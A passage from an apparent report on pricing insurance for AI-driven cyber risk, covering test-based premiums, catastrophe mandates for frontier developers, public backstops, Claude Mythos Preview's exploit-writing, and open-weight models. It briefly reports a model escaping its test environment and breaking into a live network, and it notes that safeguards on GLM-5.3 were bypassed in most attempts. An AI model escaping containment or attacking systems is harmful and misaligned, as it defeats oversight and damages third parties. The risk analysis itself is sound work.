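
The reasoning changes when a single cause would hit either every policyholder or none. An insurer that knows the chance of disaster is 2% faces the same odds as one that thinks the chance is equally likely to be 1% or 3%. The possible losses are also the same, so under expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choices under risk, both insurers should charge the same price. Hogarth and Kunreuther found that the actuaries' prices did not fit the theory in this case, so some of the extra charge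 reflects caution beyond what the odds justify.

The extra 25% to 30% that Cabantous and colleagues found was for a loss of known size. Insurers have much less information about a jump in AI capability, because they don't know the size of the loss either. Dietz and Walker (2017) derive several formulas that separate the ambiguity loading from the rest of the price. These formulas depend on the insurer's range of estimates for its chance of ruin, which is hard to establish for a jump.

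The premium for the invented policy depends heavily on how large a jump the insurer assumes. Suppose two insurers have the same claims records and equally risky customers, and each decides to charge enough to cover a jump in the year it happens. One thinks the worst realistic jump would triple the claim rate after three months. It expects claims of $5,000 per policy in such a year, so it charges about $7,600. The other fears a tenfold rise. It expects claims of $15,500, so it charges about $22,600, of which $13,500 is a loading for the jump.

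The higher price might keep the insurer solvent, which is one requirement of pricing in the strong sense. But few companies would pay $22,600 for cover with $2,000 in expected claims in an ordinary year. The insurer could instead hold capital for the bad year and charge customers only for the return on that capital. This would be much cheaper, but the insurer would still have to decide how bad that year could be.

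The other requirement is to tell safer customers from riskier ones, and a loading for general ignorance doesn't help with that. Suppose half the customers in the original $4,000 policy have a 1% chance of a claim and half have a 3% chance. If the insurer can't tell them apart, the safer customers pay for expected losses of $2,000 when theirs are only $1,000, and some will leave. If they all leave, expected losses on each remaining policy rise by $1,000, which uses up the $500 ambiguity loading and leaves the insurer losing $100 per policy, even without a jump.

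Insurers can improve their pricing by checking customers' security. A company that patches its software quickly is probably safer than one that doesn't, whatever the next AI model can do. An insurer might therefore rank its customers by risk reasonably well without knowing how many of them will claim. Ranking customers is part of pricing in the strong sense, but the insurer still wouldn't know how much to charge in total. The ranking could also change if a jump in AI capability defeated only some defences.

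Competition also limits how much insurers can charge for ambiguity. In the experiments, participants didn't have to worry about losing the customer to a cheaper rival. In the actual cyber market, rates fell for a fourth consecutive year in 2026, according to Swiss Re. An insurer that added a large loading for a capability jump that year would have raised its prices while its competitors cut theirs.

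## The case for specialised insurers and public backstops

Supporters of specialised insurance accept much of the sceptics' case. Trout and colleagues agree that claims records can't keep up with AI. In their view, competition also discourages insurers from paying for research into AI failures or sharing claims data, because rivals benefit without paying. They therefore want the industry to build shared testing, standards and incident records, and separate institutions with government support to cover catastrophes. They think that with these shared systems, companies could buy AI agent policies with limits in the billions of dollars by 2030.

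Cristian Trout, who has done much to develop this case, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that helps insurers price AI risk and provides AI cover.

### Test results in place of claims

Claims data can take a year or more to affect an insurer's prices, and by then much of what they show about AI will be out of date. Trout and colleagues would use test results as "quasi-actuarial data", meaning figures that do the work of a claims record before there are any claims. In a performance evaluation, testers run the customer's AI system on tasks like its real ones and count the failures, which gives an estimate of frequency. In red-teaming, they try to make the system do as much damage as possible, such as leaking customer data or making unauthorised payments, which gives an idea of severity. Their formula is:

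Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system factor × sector factor × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Exposure here means how much the customer uses the AI. The system factor is lower for customers with good safeguards, and the sector factor is higher where mistakes are expensive.

Suppose a finance company wants cover for a customer-service agent that handles 500,000 conversations a year. Testers simulate 10,000 conversations, and 20 end in a serious error. The insurer could then work out a premium like this:

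| Step | Where the figure comes from | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations a year | Usage records | 500,000 |
| Serious errors | Performance test, 0.2% | 1,000 |
| Errors that lead to a claim | Insurer's judgement, 1 in 50 | 20 |
| Expected loss at $1,000 a claim | Past claims and red-teaming | $20,000 |
| After factors for safeguards (0.8), sector (1.4) and accumulation (1.25) | Insurer's judgement | $28,000 |
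| Premium, with 30% for commission and return on capital | $28,000 ÷ 0.70 | $40,000 |

A competitor whose agent made ten errors in the same test would pay $20,000. The insurer can therefore tell safer customers from riskier ones before either has made a claim, which is one requirement of pricing in the strong sense. Testers can also repeat the test every few months. If the finance company switched to a new model in March and the next test found 60 errors, the insurer would learn within months that it was charging a third of the right price.

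The score can mislead the insurer. Twenty errors in 10,000 conversations is consistent with a true error rate of about 0.12% to 0.31%, so the right premium could be between $24,000 and $62,000. A longer test would narrow that range, but rare, expensive failures are harder to estimate. Suppose one conversation in a million causes a $100,000 loss. This would add $50,000 a year to the expected loss, more than all the other errors together, but the 10,000-conversation test would have only a 1% chance of finding it. Red-teamers might find the flaw, but they couldn't say how often customers would run into it.

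Two important figures in the example don't come from tests. One is the share of errors that lead to claims, which Trout and colleagues' formula does not list separately. If customers became twice as likely to sue, the correct premium would double even though the AI had not changed. The other is the accumulation loading, which Trout and colleagues say is the greatest source of uncertainty. For now, they advise insurers to exclude losses caused by failures at the companies that supply the underlying models. Excluding them makes the test-based price easier to defend, but it leaves customers exposed to the shared failures that worry the sceptics most.

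Trout and colleagues' tests, which they call forward-looking, can't cover unreleased models, and neither can the ones Gallagher Re wants. Insurers also learn little from the tests about criminals who use someone else's AI, and Trout and colleagues concede that insurers will always struggle to price criminal misuse. Testing therefore helps most when a jump makes customers' own AI more dangerous, and much less when it gives hackers better tools.

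They also offer evidence from cyber insurance that technical expertise improves insurers' results. Among the 20 largest American cyber insurance groups, the gap in loss ratios between the best and worst quartiles grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, as ransomware surged. But sorting insurers by their results will produce a gap, and some of it is luck. The evidence would be more convincing if the same insurers did better every year. Trout and colleagues do note that specialists such as Beazley, which combine insurance with security services, report low loss ratios.

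### Insurance for the developers

In an article on regulation through insurance, Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, proposes that governments make the few developers of frontier models buy cover for catastrophes. Trout says the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company did not fund the research. The mandate would have these terms:

- It would apply only to developers at the very frontier, and only to named catastrophic harms.
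- Each policy would have a limit of about $2 billion or more.
- Insurers could not exclude failures of critical infrastructure, harm from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or system-wide failures caused by widespread use of AI agents.
- The insurer would need a strong financial rating, such as an A from AM Best.
- A developer could not use a pure captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company.

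Large technology companies such as Google and Microsoft already have captive insurers. A captive can help its parent budget for losses, but the same group still pays any claim, and the parent can tell its subsidiary what to charge. Trout wants an outside insurer that would lose its own money in a disaster and so have a reason to question the developer.

The existing market probably couldn't meet this requirement. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects a few might sell cover of up to a few hundred million dollars, at a yearly price of 6% to 10% of the limit. By comparison, cyber insurance typically costs 0.05% to 0.5% of the limit. Trout expects the market to fail for cover much above $500 million.

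At an annual premium of 10% of the limit, ten years of premiums would pay for one total loss, before expenses, and at 6% it would take about 17 years. The insurers may think a disaster is that likely, but they are probably also charging a great deal for ambiguity and capital. The figures are informal estimates, not prices of policies anyone has bought, so they are better evidence of insurers' reluctance than of the risk.

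A $2 billion policy would pay only 2% of a $100 billion loss. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) argues that pooling doesn't work well for such rare disasters anyway, and that the main benefit of insurance comes from giving insurers a large stake in preventing them. An insurer facing a possible $2 billion claim would have good reason to pay for models of how AI could cause a catastrophe instead of waiting for claims.

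Trout's 2025 article supports this with case studies of cyber, pandemic, nuclear and terrorism insurance. Trout concludes that insurers price risks fairly well when they know about them but can't measure them precisely, and badly when they haven't thought of them. A jump in AI capability is now a known possibility, which is a reason to think insurers can price it. But a jump could also create a kind of harm that the mandate doesn't list. Trout recommends that insurers search regularly for new threats, though no search can find them all.

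### Who would provide the cover

Trout's first choice is a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. AI developers would pay premiums into it and cover one another's catastrophic losses. It would have no outside shareholders, so it could return any surplus to its members. Each developer would also have a financial reason to care about its competitors' safety, and could benefit from safety research that would be too expensive for it to fund alone.

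If the developers refused to cooperate, the government could set up a joint underwriting association. This is a pool of insurers that agree, or are forced by the government, to jointly cover a risk the ordinary market won't take. Trout expects such an association to charge more than a mutual and invest less in preventing losses, but still considers it a good second choice. The threat of one might also persuade developers to form a mutual.

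Neither could pay for the very largest losses. Trout and colleagues suggest combining a mutual with conventional insurance, catastrophe bonds and a government backstop. Here is an invented version, with a loss of $3 billion and one of $30 billion:

| Part of the loss | Who pays | $3 billion loss | $30 billion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $0.5 billion | The developer responsible | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
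| $0.5 billion to $1 billion | Conventional insurers | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | The developers' mutual | $2 billion | $9 billion |
| $10 billion to $12 billion | Catastrophe bond investors | None | $2 billion |
| Above $12 billion | The government | None | $18 billion |

Suppose the mutual has five equal members and collects what it needs from them after a loss. The developer that caused the $3 billion loss would pay the first $500 million and a fifth of the mutual's bill, for a total of $900 million, or 30% of the loss. After the $30 billion loss it would pay $2.3 billion, or less than 8%. It would pay nothing more for damage above $12 billion.

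This is the moral hazard objection, that people take less care when someone else pays. It should be judged against what would happen without insurance. If the developer had only $10 billion, it could lose no more than that, and the victims would go without the other $20 billion. Insurance would compensate the victims, but it would also cut the developer's loss from $10 billion to $2.3 billion. Trout doubts that a company's safety efforts change much once its potential losses are very large. That is plausible, but a developer racing competitors might well take a risk that could cost it $2.3 billion and avoid one that could bankrupt it.

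The insurance therefore has to replace the incentive it removes. Conventional insurers can charge riskier developers more if they can identify them. Members of a mutual have reason to watch one another, since each would pay $1.8 billion for another's $30 billion disaster. Bond investors put up their money in advance, so it will be there when needed, but they know far less about a model than its developer does. Catastrophe bonds also make up only about 0.5% of the cyber market, according to Trout and colleagues.

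A public backstop does little to encourage care unless the government charges for it or attaches conditions. Trout and colleagues reply that governments already provide an implicit backstop, because they could hardly refuse to help after a national disaster. If a government promised that help in advance, it could demand premiums, security measures and information in return.

A mutual has another weakness that the table doesn't show. An AI disaster could frighten investors away from the whole industry, leaving the mutual's members short of money just when each had to find $1.8 billion. Members might also use similar methods and have the same kind of accident. A joint underwriting association would be safer in this respect because general insurers have income from many other risks, although the disaster could also reduce the value of their investments.

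### Nuclear power and terrorism

The nuclear industry has used a similar arrangement for decades. Electricity companies refused to invest in nuclear plants until insurance limited their possible losses, and insurers wouldn't offer enough cover without help. Trout and colleagues say that under the American Price-Anderson Act, conventional insurers pay about the first $500 million after an accident, the nuclear industry collectively pays about the next $13 billion, and the government covers losses beyond that.

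The US nuclear industry has both kinds of insurer that Trout recommends for AI. American Nuclear Insurers, a joint underwriting company, provides some of the cover that the law requires, and plant operators own a mutual called Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. Nuclear insurers vary premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports, and Trout says their estimate of accident rates in the 1970s was better than the government's. Trout and colleagues say that the Price-Anderson system has earned the government a modest net profit.

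This is good evidence that a specialised insurer can cover a dangerous technology with very few past accidents to learn from, but weaker evidence about sudden change. Trout and colleagues estimate that the cycle of building a technology, using it and learning from the results takes about 50 years for nuclear plants and eight months for AI agents. They see this as an advantage because AI insurers will learn faster. But what a tester learns about an AI model may be out of date before the policy ends, whereas engineers' knowledge of a nuclear plant stays useful for decades.

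Insurers may withdraw cover if they discover a risk only after paying for it, as happened with terrorism insurance in the United States. Standard commercial policies there covered terrorism before September 2001, according to *Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Prompted by 9/11 Still Waits for Reauthorization* (Hemenway, 2026). The attacks of 11 September caused $32.5 billion in losses, and Trout says insurers then quickly restricted terrorism cover or stopped selling it. Banks often require borrowers to have such cover, so major building projects and commercial flights stopped until the government intervened.

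Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which created a federal backstop. It applies only if the Treasury Secretary certifies an act of terrorism and losses reach a set threshold. Insurers first pay a deductible and then share the remaining cost with the government. The programme shows that a backstop can bring insurers back to a market. However, it has never had to pay for a certified attack, as Hemenway (2026) notes in *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*, so it does not show that anyone has found the right price for terrorism.

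Trout and colleagues criticise the programme as a straight subsidy, unlike the nuclear system, and cite evidence that it has led to moral hazard. They would prefer an AI backstop that makes the industry pay a substantial share first.

The terrorism programme is also temporary. Congress has renewed it four times, and it will expire at the end of 2027 without another renewal. The House of Representatives passed an extension in June 2026 by 373 votes to 15, according to *Senate committee clears TRIA extension as brokers flag market uncertainty* (Recamara, 2026). The Senate passed its own version on 28 September. Both bills would extend the programme by seven years, to 2034, but they differ on key thresholds, according to *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution* (Rosanes, 2026). On 7 December, Newsroom America reported that the House was due to vote on a terrorism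 insurance bill the next day.

An AI backstop with an expiry date would add to the uncertainty insurers have to price. A one-year policy sold in February 2027 will still be running when the current federal terrorism insurance programme ends, so its insurer has to consider whether Congress will renew the programme as well as the risk of an attack.

It would also be harder to decide when an AI backstop should pay. Officials can usually tell whether a bombing was terrorism, but criminals may use AI for only part of an ordinary ransomware attack. And if the threshold applied to each event separately, a run of medium-sized attacks might never trigger the backstop, just as it might never trigger a catastrophe bond.

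### Cost, expertise and the law

At the prices Trout heard from insurers, $2 billion of cover would cost a developer $120 million to $200 million a year. Trout believes the largest developers could afford this, and suggests that smaller ones might need less cover. Testing would be a bigger burden for ordinary customers. A $20,000 red-team exercise would use up half of the $40,000 premium in the earlier example. Trout and colleagues accept that thorough assessment is too slow and expensive for many customers today. They expect automated tests, and usage data from cloud companies and AI developers, to reduce the cost.

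Insurers already depend on AI developers for expertise, and that plan would make them depend on developers for information too. Trout acknowledges that nearly all the relevant knowledge is inside the AI industry. A mutual could borrow engineers from its members, as happens in the nuclear industry, but those engineers would be helping to set their own employers' premiums. Competing members might keep one another from understating the risks, but they might also share the same optimism about AI, and they would all benefit from lower premiums.

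Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, two critics of regulation through insurance, argue from the experience of cyber insurance that insurers will find it very hard to price the risk of an individual AI company. Trout agrees that this is difficult, but says insurers can still base premiums on a company's size, its sector and how widely it sells its products. This would make rapid expansion more expensive and might slow a reckless race. But two developers alike in these respects would pay the same premium even if one was much more careful, so this wouldn't be pricing in the strong sense.

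Governments could provide some independent knowledge. Trout and colleagues suggest that governments share summary scores from classified tests, such as tests of how much a model would help someone build a biological weapon. A private insurer couldn't run these tests itself, and the results would be directly relevant to the catastrophes in Trout's mandate.

Even a well-informed insurer would need to know when a developer is legally responsible for harm, because liability insurance pays only in those cases. If criminals used a frontier model to shut down a power grid, a court might decide that the developer had taken reasonable care, in which case the $2 billion policy would pay the victims nothing. The insurer's price would therefore depend as much on how it expects courts to rule as on the model.

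Courts often judge reasonable care by what the rest of an industry does. Trout points out that this could give a single insurer covering every developer a reason to keep safety standards low, because higher standards would make its customers easier to sue. Trout therefore favours no-fault, or strict, liability for AI catastrophes, under which victims would not have to prove carelessness. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) also recommends strict liability for some AI harms, and compulsory insurance for some uses. To deal with catastrophes too large to insure, it recommends expanding punitive damages, which courts award to punish a defendant. Some other scholars would limit or ban punitive damages, because insurers can more easily cover a liability when they know how large it can be.

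## Whether a jump in AI capability quickly becomes insured losses

Any extra insurance claims from a new AI model may take months to arrive or may never come. Claude Mythos Preview is the best case for studying this delay because outside groups have tested it and there are eight months of events to examine since Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026.

### What Mythos could do

To break into a computer through a software flaw, an attacker has to find the flaw and then write an exploit, code that takes advantage of it. Anthropic's *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that Mythos could do both in every major operating system and web browser. It found a 27-year-old flaw in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD during a search of about a thousand runs that cost less than $20,000 in total. Anthropic engineers with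 no security training asked Mythos to write exploits overnight and had a complete, working one by morning.

The change was most obvious in writing exploits. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos succeeded 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment. Carlini and colleagues say Anthropic did not train Mythos specifically to write exploits and that the ability came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, so an insurer watching only for models built for hacking would have missed the change.

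Outsiders couldn't check most of these claims in April, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and Anthropic kept the details secret. Anthropic also withheld Mythos from general release. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to companies that could use the model to fix their own software, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations.

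Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos solved 73% of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version succeeded in 6 of 10. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI therefore couldn't say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended company, which is the most important question for an insurer with careful customers.

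### A step or a steep trend

Mythos counts as a capability jump only if it went well beyond what the earlier trend predicted. AISI measures the length of a hacking task by how long a human expert would need to complete it, and tracks the length that models can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months. An insurer would have planned for a 2.8-fold rise over a year using the first estimate, or a 5.9-fold rise using the second. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* found that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

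*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing. It puts Mythos about seven months ahead of trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. If the length of task a model can handle doubles every 4.7 months, a seven-month lead means handling tasks about 2.8 times as long as expected, and the ends of the interval correspond to 1.6 and 6.8 times. This conversion is rough because Epoch AI and AISI measure different things, but even the middle figure would be a large error in an insurer's plan for the year.

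Some evidence also suggests that Mythos was a point on a steep trend. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead of Epoch AI's trend line, so progress may have sped up at more than one company. AISI says it is unclear whether the two models are an isolated break or part of a new trend. It also calculated that the length of software engineering tasks that models can complete had been doubling every 4.2 months, and that including Mythos shortened the doubling time only to 4 months.

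The evidence for a jump is weaker for finding flaws than for exploiting them. Epoch AI found that 21 organisations disclosed 142% more serious flaws in April than the 2025 average, and 262% more in May. But Project Glasswing had also provided up to $100 million of computing credits for the search, so older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. The maintainers of curl, heavily checked software for transferring data, had already used several AI tools on it, and Mythos found only one more flaw, which was minor.

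Mythos therefore looks like a jump in writing exploits, a doubtful one in finding flaws, and close to the trend in software engineering generally. An insurer that followed only the general trend would have missed the jump in writing exploits, which is the most relevant to cyber claims. Watching for new releases wouldn't have been enough either. Epoch AI found that an early version of Mythos was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, while the version given to partners in April was much better.

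### The links between capability and a claim

A better model normally leads to a cyber claim only if an attacker obtains the model, wants to use it, builds a working attack, finds an unprotected target and causes a loss that a policy covers.

| Link | What can slow or break it | What can strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Restricted release and safeguards | Theft, or a comparable model anyone can download |
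| Intent | Older methods still make money | AI that can run a whole attack cheaply |
| Working attack | Many flaws are hard to exploit | Published fixes that reveal the flaw |
| Unprotected target | Patching and monitoring | More flaws than maintainers can fix |
| Insured loss | No policy, or a loss below the deductible | One flaw that affects many policyholders |

How quickly losses follow a jump in capability depends partly on what attackers want. Sanabria's *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (2026) argued in September that most criminals want easy money and can still get it from flaws that are years old. Sanabria had seen no rise in the use of previously unknown flaws, but expected criminals to adopt AI quickly once it could do the entire job. An AI model may also attack without a criminal directing it. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes an incident in July in which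 a model escaped its test environment and broke into another organisation's live network. Booz Allen sells cyber services and so may have an interest in stressing such risks, but an insurer should still take the possibility seriously, because a victim could claim even if nobody had planned the attack.

Even a serious effort can fail to produce a working attack. Mythos found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, but Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to exploit. Mythos also found a flaw in software that separates customers' systems on shared computers, but couldn't turn it into a working exploit.

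Fixing a flaw can also help attackers for a short time, because the fix shows them where to look. Ament, Edelman and Barry tested this in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (2026) with GLM-5.3, a model that anyone can download. The model used fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users, and produced working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. A customer who installs every update on the day it arrives would still have been exposed.

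The invented policy from earlier shows how much these links matter. Its claim rate is 2% a year. Suppose a quarter of those claims begin with a software flaw and the rest with stolen passwords or fraudulent emails. If a new model tripled the claims that begin with software flaws and didn't affect the others, the total rate would rise only to 3%. If that happened after three months, the expected loss for the year would rise from $2,000 to $2,750, and the insurer would still have $150 of the $900 it had set aside for ambiguity and its investors. For the total rate to triple to 6%, claims that begin with software flaws would have to rise ninefold.

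### What happened in autumn 2026

Six months after Mythos was announced, a run of serious security problems was called "Black October". Lambert (2026) described it in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* as the point when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise.

The problems included critical flaws in GitLab, a service that companies use to store and develop code, and PHP2Shell, which involved the programming language PHP. A disclosed flaw can cause a loss only if an attacker reaches an unpatched target. Lambert's best guess was that more people and money were going into fixing software behind the scenes, although the number of known flaws was rising exponentially and would take a long time to level off.

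Lambert also cites a Wall Street Journal report that the specialists who respond to cyber attacks were strained, and takes this as a sign that the system was working. Insurers have reason to be more concerned, because if many policyholders need the same specialists in the same week, some will wait longer to resume work and claim for more lost income.

At the end of the month, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals amid suspicions that hackers had stolen billions in cryptocurrency. Lambert considers the cryptocurrency industry a poor guide to whether software flaws are causing new harm, because it has a long history of hacks. A large theft is not in itself evidence that AI helped the thieves, so an insurer would need to know whether and how it did before using the case to estimate how better models will affect claims.

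### Claims under other names

Insurers have recorded few claims as AI-related. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the insurer Allianz ranks AI as the second-biggest concern of businesses, yet AI isn't among the top 20 causes in its claims data. Allianz says insurers file many AI losses under cyber, directors' liability or product liability, and most insurers have no system for tracking AI's part in them. Michael Daum, who leads Allianz's AI claims centre, says the confirmed losses are almost certainly only a small part of the total.

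In one of Allianz's cases, an outage disrupted a large retailer's supply-chain platform, which the retailer also relied on for AI forecasting and warehouse management. Staff had to go back to paper, picked the wrong products and fell behind. Daum thinks dependence on AI contributed more to the loss than the outage did, but an insurer would naturally record the cause as an outage. Allianz's *AI Risk* also describes a large "grey area" of cases in which AI probably played a role that investigators can't prove.

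Daum's "tip of the iceberg" is a judgement rather than a count. Many of the hidden losses have little to do with a capability jump, such as those from lawsuits by investors who say a company exaggerated its use of AI. The most relevant category is what Allianz calls AI-accelerated loss, in which criminals use AI to commit more fraud or launch more attacks.

Mislabelled claims still cost money, so a large rise in attacks would show up in an insurer's total. The insurer with 10,000 policies normally expects about 50 claims a quarter, and chance alone would rarely take the number above 64. If the yearly claim rate rose from 2% to 3%, the insurer would expect 75. It could notice the increase even if no claim mentioned AI, although reporting delays would make the increase harder to see at first. The labels matter when the insurer sets its next price, because it needs to know whether the extra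 claims came from one criminal gang, which the police might catch, or from AI tools that will keep improving.

### How long before attackers catch up

Restricting a model such as Mythos delays attackers only until they can get something similar. That will most likely be an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Developers of closed models can monitor and ban users, but AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that a developer permanently loses this control once it releases the weights. Users can also remove safeguards from their own copies.

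In July 2026, AISI put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones on hacking tasks, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months, based on GLM-5.3. The gap in general ability is shorter. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found the best open-weight model 93 days behind on 3 December. An insurer that used general scores to judge hacking tools would therefore underestimate how far open-weight models lag in hacking.

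Experts also disagree about whether open-weight models have caught up with Mythos. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, written for Anthropic in September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) said that similarly capable models had arrived. They used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts. But GLM-5.3 came out in August, and if it trailed the leading models by the six or seven months that Epoch AI measured, it would match those of early 2026, before Mythos. It may therefore still have been some way behind Mythos. Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer and has a reason to stress the model's dangers, though the Firefox experiment confirms that it can write serious exploits.

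The length of the delay makes a large difference to an insurer. Suppose the same $4,000 policy is sold on 1 January and a restricted model appears on 1 April. Once criminals have a comparable model, the claim rate rises from 2% to 6%.

| Delay before criminals catch up | Months at the higher rate | Expected loss for the year | Insurer's result per policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | $5,000 | −$2,100 |
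| 3 months | 6 | $4,000 | −$1,100 |
| 6 months | 3 | $3,000 | −$100 |
| 9 months | 0 | $2,000 | +$900 |

With a six-month delay, the insurer almost breaks even on this policy even if it does nothing. But a policy sold at the old price on 30 September would spend its whole term at the higher rate and lose the insurer $3,100. If renewals are spread evenly through the year, an insurer that changed its prices on 1 April would have repriced half its policies by October. The delay therefore mainly helps insurers that act on the first announcement, before they see any extra claims.

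### When the warning fails

The delay would disappear if someone stole a restricted model's weights. The thief could run the model without safeguards or monitoring, and insurers might not learn of the theft until claims arrived. A less serious failure may already have happened. SingerLewak's *Anthropic’s Mythos Preview* (2026) describes reported unauthorised access to Mythos through an outside supplier in April, the month of the announcement. By the end of April, Anthropic had not named the supplier or explained how the access happened. A developer can cut off unauthorised access, which it can't do with a stolen copy, but every partner and supplier is another place where the restriction can fail.

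*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued in June that open-weight models had already made restricted access pointless. This was probably premature. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, rated the hacking ability of GLM-5.2, the leading open-weight model that month, as similar to that of Opus 4.6, which had managed only two Firefox exploits. The restriction still provided extra time in June, but much less of it was left by the time GLM-5.3 arrived in August.

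Future delays could also be shorter because AI is speeding up AI research. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, examined progress at Anthropic for eleven weeks and concluded in November that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9 times the old pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with considerable uncertainty.

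Readers can't fully check these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help competitors.

If Anthropic progressed faster while open-weight developers kept their old pace, those developers and the criminals who use their models would fall further behind. But open-weight developers can also use AI in their research. If they became 1.4 times as fast, a gap that would have taken six and a half months to close would take about four and a half. At 1.9 times as fast, it would take less than three and a half. METR did not show that they have sped up this much, but AISI found that the delay shrank between 2025 and mid-2026, which is some evidence of a speedup.

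An insurer selling one-year policies would have a problem even if the delay between new capabilities and losses stayed the same. If models improved at twice the old pace, they would improve as much during one policy as they used to during two. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Lorica also cautions that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers and may not apply to messier work. Writing exploits, a concern for cyber insurers, is a task with a clear answer because a model can run the exploit to test whether it works.

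## Whether catastrophe models can represent a change in the threat

If an insurer waits for claims to show how AI has changed its losses, it learns too late to correct that year's prices. To look ahead, many insurers use catastrophe models, which are computer simulations of many possible years of disasters. These models can include a year when attackers suddenly become more dangerous, but someone first has to decide how dangerous the attackers would be and how likely such a year is.

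### How a cyber catastrophe model works

Modellers begin with a list of events that could hit many companies at once, such as a long cloud outage or malware that spreads by itself. They give each event a yearly frequency, then work out its footprint, the set of companies that rely on the affected technology and would lose money. CyberCube's *SPoF Intelligence*, a database for working out footprints, lists more than 55,000 single points of failure, meaning products and suppliers that many companies share, and more than a billion links between companies and the technology they use.

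Modellers then estimate how much each company would lose and apply the terms of its policy. Besides a deductible and a limit, cover for lost income often has a waiting period, the hours that must pass before the insurer starts to pay. Waiting periods kept claims down in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed more than 8 million Windows computers. According to *Behind the Firewall* (2025), a study by the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter, 90% of the systems were working again within 12 hours, roughly the usual waiting period.

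Suppose a cloud outage stops 1,200 of an insurer's 10,000 customers for three days, and each loses $20,000 a day. A 12-hour waiting period takes $10,000 off each $60,000 loss, and the deductible takes off another $10,000. The insurer pays each customer $40,000, or $48 million in all. The computer does the same sum for every event on the list, then simulates next year thousands of times, drawing at random which events happen. Here is an invented model with only three events:

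| Event | Years in which it happens, out of 10,000 | Customers with a claim | Average payment | Insurer's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-day cloud outage | 200 | 1,200 | $40,000 | $48 million |
| Destructive malware | 80 | 2,000 | $100,000 | $200 million |
| Long failure of an AI provider | 30 | 4,000 | $100,000 | $400 million |

The worst 30 simulated years cost $400 million each and the next 80 cost about $200 million each, so the fiftieth-worst year costs about $200 million. This is the 1-in-200 probable maximum loss, the amount that losses should exceed in no more than one year in 200. Insurers use such figures to decide how much capital to hold and how much reinsurance to buy.

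The insurer can represent a more dangerous world by changing the inputs. If every event became twice as frequent, the 60 worst years would cost $400 million each, and the 1-in-200 loss would double to $400 million. The 1-in-50 loss, which is the loss in the 200th-worst year, would rise from $48 million to $200 million.

AI could affect the other inputs too. Guy Carpenter's *Outlook on AI-Driven Systemic Risks and Opportunities*, written with CyberCube, predicts that attackers with AI will reach more companies in each campaign and stay undetected for longer, which would increase both the footprint and the loss per company. It also predicts that large, well-prepared companies will become safer while smaller and less prepared ones become more exposed. An insurer with mostly small customers could therefore do badly after a jump even if the industry's total losses barely changed.

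### Why hackers are harder to model than hurricanes

Insurers first used catastrophe models for natural disasters, which suit the method better than cyberattacks do. Verisk's *2026 Global Modeled Catastrophe Losses* (2026) explains that the company's modellers start from what is physically possible and narrow it down to what is probable. They can do this for hurricanes because physics limits a storm's strength, but there is no physical limit on how many companies one piece of malware can reach.

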